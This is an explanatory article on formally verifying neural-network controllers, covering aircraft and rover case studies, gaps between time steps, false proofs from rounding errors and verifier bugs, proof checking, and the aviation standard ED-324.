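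In the first case study, an aircraft taxis at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 m of the runway's centre line. A network estimates its offset and heading from images taken by a wing camera. Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on simulated images and chose bounds that contain a given share of them. With bounds that contain up to 99.68% of the errors, they verified that the aircraft stays safe for 20 seconds from its starting state. With bounds for 99.7%, the same controller was unsafe from that start, but controllers with other gains were still safe. The analysis also showed that some gains fail because the controller reacts too strongly to the offset, so an error in the estimated offset makes it over-correct and leave the runway. Other gains make it react too strongly to the heading, and the aircraft can then drift off the runway while its estimates indicate that it is aligned.

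The remaining 0.32% is about one image in 310. If the camera took ten images a second and the errors were independent, a 20-second run would have a 47% chance of including at least one error outside the bounds. The proof would not cover such a run, although one such error would rarely steer the aircraft off the runway. Images from a real camera could also cause larger errors than simulated images.

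The second case study is a rover that drives at 1 m/s in the dark. Each second after it last uses its headlights, its position error can grow by 0.1 m along each axis and its heading error by 0.02 radians. Lin and colleagues analysed a predictive controller and a neural network trained to imitate it. Bounding the controllers' outputs took about 30 minutes, and computing the value function took 20 seconds. The unsafe region was larger for the network, partly because it imitates the predictive controller imperfectly and partly because its bounds are loose.

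They also simulated the predictive controller with random errors, 10,000 times from each grid state, but missed many unsafe states that the worst-case analysis found. The estimates had settled after a tenth of the runs, so more simulations would have helped little. They then computed how long the rover can safely drive in the dark from each state, and used the result to switch on the lights only when necessary.

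Lin and colleagues compared their method with NNV 2.0, a tool that propagates reachable sets, on a simpler rover problem with one obstacle. Over 2.5 seconds, NNV's set of possibly unsafe starts was 3.2 times as large as theirs. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, and their method took about 27 seconds on a graphics processor. Some of the difference in size comes from the wrapping effect, because NNV drew a new box at every step. Lin and colleagues' smaller set is probably closer to the truth, but its guarantee is weaker because they used an ordinary grid solver, which doesn't give a strict proof.

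### What happens between time steps

The one-dimensional example is a discrete version of the continuous system dx/dt = x + u + d, made using the forward Euler method with a time step of 0.01. This method assumes that the rate of change stays constant during each step. The resulting error is harmless at this time step. The exact growth factor per step is 1.01005 instead of 1.01, and the edge of the reach-avoid set stays at 0.5. With a time step of 0.5, a deviation grows by a factor of 1.5 per step in the Euler version and 1.65 in the continuous system. After four steps the factors are 5.1 and 7.4, so a certificate based on the discrete version could be false for the continuous system.

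Akinwande and colleagues also used forward Euler in their tests of CLIPPER. They warn that a tool's performance in continuous time doesn't automatically carry over to discrete versions, because the closed-loop behaviour differs. For the same reason, CLIPPER's proofs apply directly only to the discrete systems, not the continuous ones.

Even if the discrete model is exact, a proof that checks the constraint only at the time steps can miss a violation between them. A car driving at 10 m/s with a time step of 0.1 s moves a metre between checks, which is enough to clip the corner of an obstacle. A simple remedy is to enlarge every obstacle by half that distance, since the car is always within 0.05 s of a check. This removes half a metre of free space on every side of each obstacle.

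Continuous-time tools compute an enclosure, a set that contains every state the system can occupy during the whole step. One method guesses an enclosure and then checks it. Suppose the state starts between −0.55 and −0.45 with u = −1 and |d| ≤ 0.5, and the guess for the next 0.01 time units is B = [−0.58, −0.44]. Within B, the rate of change x + u + d lies between −2.08 and −0.94. As long as the state stays in B, it can fall by at most 0.0208 and cannot rise, so it stays in [−0.5708, −0.45]. This interval lies strictly inside B, so no trajectory can leave B during the step, and the interval is itself a valid enclosure. If it didn't fit inside B, the program would have to try a larger guess or a shorter step. An enclosure takes more computation than a discrete update and is wider than the set of states at the end of the step.

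### False proofs and how to check them

Computers round numbers, so the order of operations can change a result. In double precision, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) warned that such errors can invalidate a verifier's guarantee. Szász and colleagues showed that a correct proof about the ideal network need not hold for the deployed network, and none of the verifiers they tested was sound for the deployed network.

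Their networks were built to mislead verifiers, so the result matters most to someone who receives a network from an untrusted source. An analyst can treat rounding in a controller as a disturbance if there is a proven bound on how much it changes the output. A bound of 0.00001 would move the edge of the example's reach-avoid set only from 0.5 to 0.49999. Szász and colleagues suggest that a verifier could follow the exact precision and order of operations of the deployed computer. The resulting proof would apply only to that configuration, so changing the processor or software library could require a new proof.

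Ordinary bugs have also produced false proofs. In the 2023 verification competition, the verifier Marabou reported that it had proved every property in a set of image-recognition problems. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) write in *SoundnessBench* that the organisers later found the result unsound because of problems with an external solver. They trained 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples and ran several verifiers on them. Based on their percentages, the 2023 version of Marabou returned 29 false proofs, and α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT returned up to ten each.

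All the false proofs from α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a shared library that computed wrong bounds for some average-pooling layers, which combine neighbouring values in an image. The developers have since fixed it. The cause of Marabou's errors is unknown. Zhou and colleagues found no false proofs for plain fully connected networks, the kind that most verified controllers use, but their tests can't rule out other bugs. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists 403 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for Marabou, so some of these may not be false proofs.

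One answer is to have the verifier output its proof so that a separate program can check it. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that engineers then have to trust only the checker, which is much simpler than the verifier. Anyone can check a counterexample by running it through the network, but a proof that none exists takes more work to check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes such a proof as a tree that follows the verifier's case splits, with a list of numbers at each leaf that shows why that case is impossible.

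In the one-dimensional example, suppose that x ≤ −0.45, d ≤ 0.5 and u = −1, and the verifier reports that the next state y must be below −0.459. Its proof is the list of weights 1.01 and 0.01. The checker multiplies the first inequality by 1.01 and the second by 0.01, then adds them to get 1.01x + 0.01d ≤ −0.4495. Since y = 1.01x + 0.01d − 0.01, it follows that y ≤ −0.4595, which contradicts y ≥ −0.459. This check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the weights.

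*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) reports the first checker for neural-network proofs that is itself proved correct. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) makes the proofs more efficient to produce by verifying a simplified network, then proving that it covers the original's behaviour. Marabou can produce proofs for several piecewise-linear activation functions, but Zhou and colleagues point out that proof production can't be used to test most other verifiers. A checked proof still applies to the ideal network, so it doesn't remove the rounding problem.

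### Hardware tests and aviation standards

Hardware tests are mainly useful for checking the assumptions, since the mathematics doesn't depend on the tests. The earlier tests with racing drones, a car and a quadcopter give only partial support, because each machine relied partly on steps that no proof covered.

Engineers can use recorded data to check a disturbance bound, but they need precise sensors. In the one-dimensional example, each pair of successive states gives an estimate of the disturbance:

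d(t) = (x(t+1) − 1.01x(t))/0.01 − u(t)

An error of 0.001 in each state can change this estimate by 0.2, so sensors accurate to 0.001 can't reliably distinguish a disturbance of 0.5 from one of 0.6. That difference determines whether a start at 0.45 is good.

Manganaris and colleagues argue that full certainty is almost never achievable in unstructured environments and expect practical methods to give up some of their strong guarantees. They also note that many verification tools handle only fairly small feedforward networks, while the best robot controllers increasingly use transformers and diffusion models.

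Aviation has not yet settled what counts as evidence for a neural controller. Existing aviation standards rely on tracing each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, which is impossible for trained weights. *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, from the engineering standards organisation SAE International, analyses why existing standards can't be reliably used for AI. SAE and EUROCAE, which develops European aviation standards, have had a joint committee on the subject since 2019. The committee is writing a standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 at SAE.

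EUROCAE opened a draft of ED-324 for public comment in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). At the time, the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). But EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), which came out in June 2026, still lists ED-324 as under development.

Guidance for controllers trained by reinforcement learning may take longer. EUROCAE plans a separate report on reinforcement learning and the gaps in ED-324, with a target date of 30 June 2027. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency also commissioned a two-year project from Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis to find concrete ways for manufacturers to meet its "learning assurance" requirements, and has published the results.
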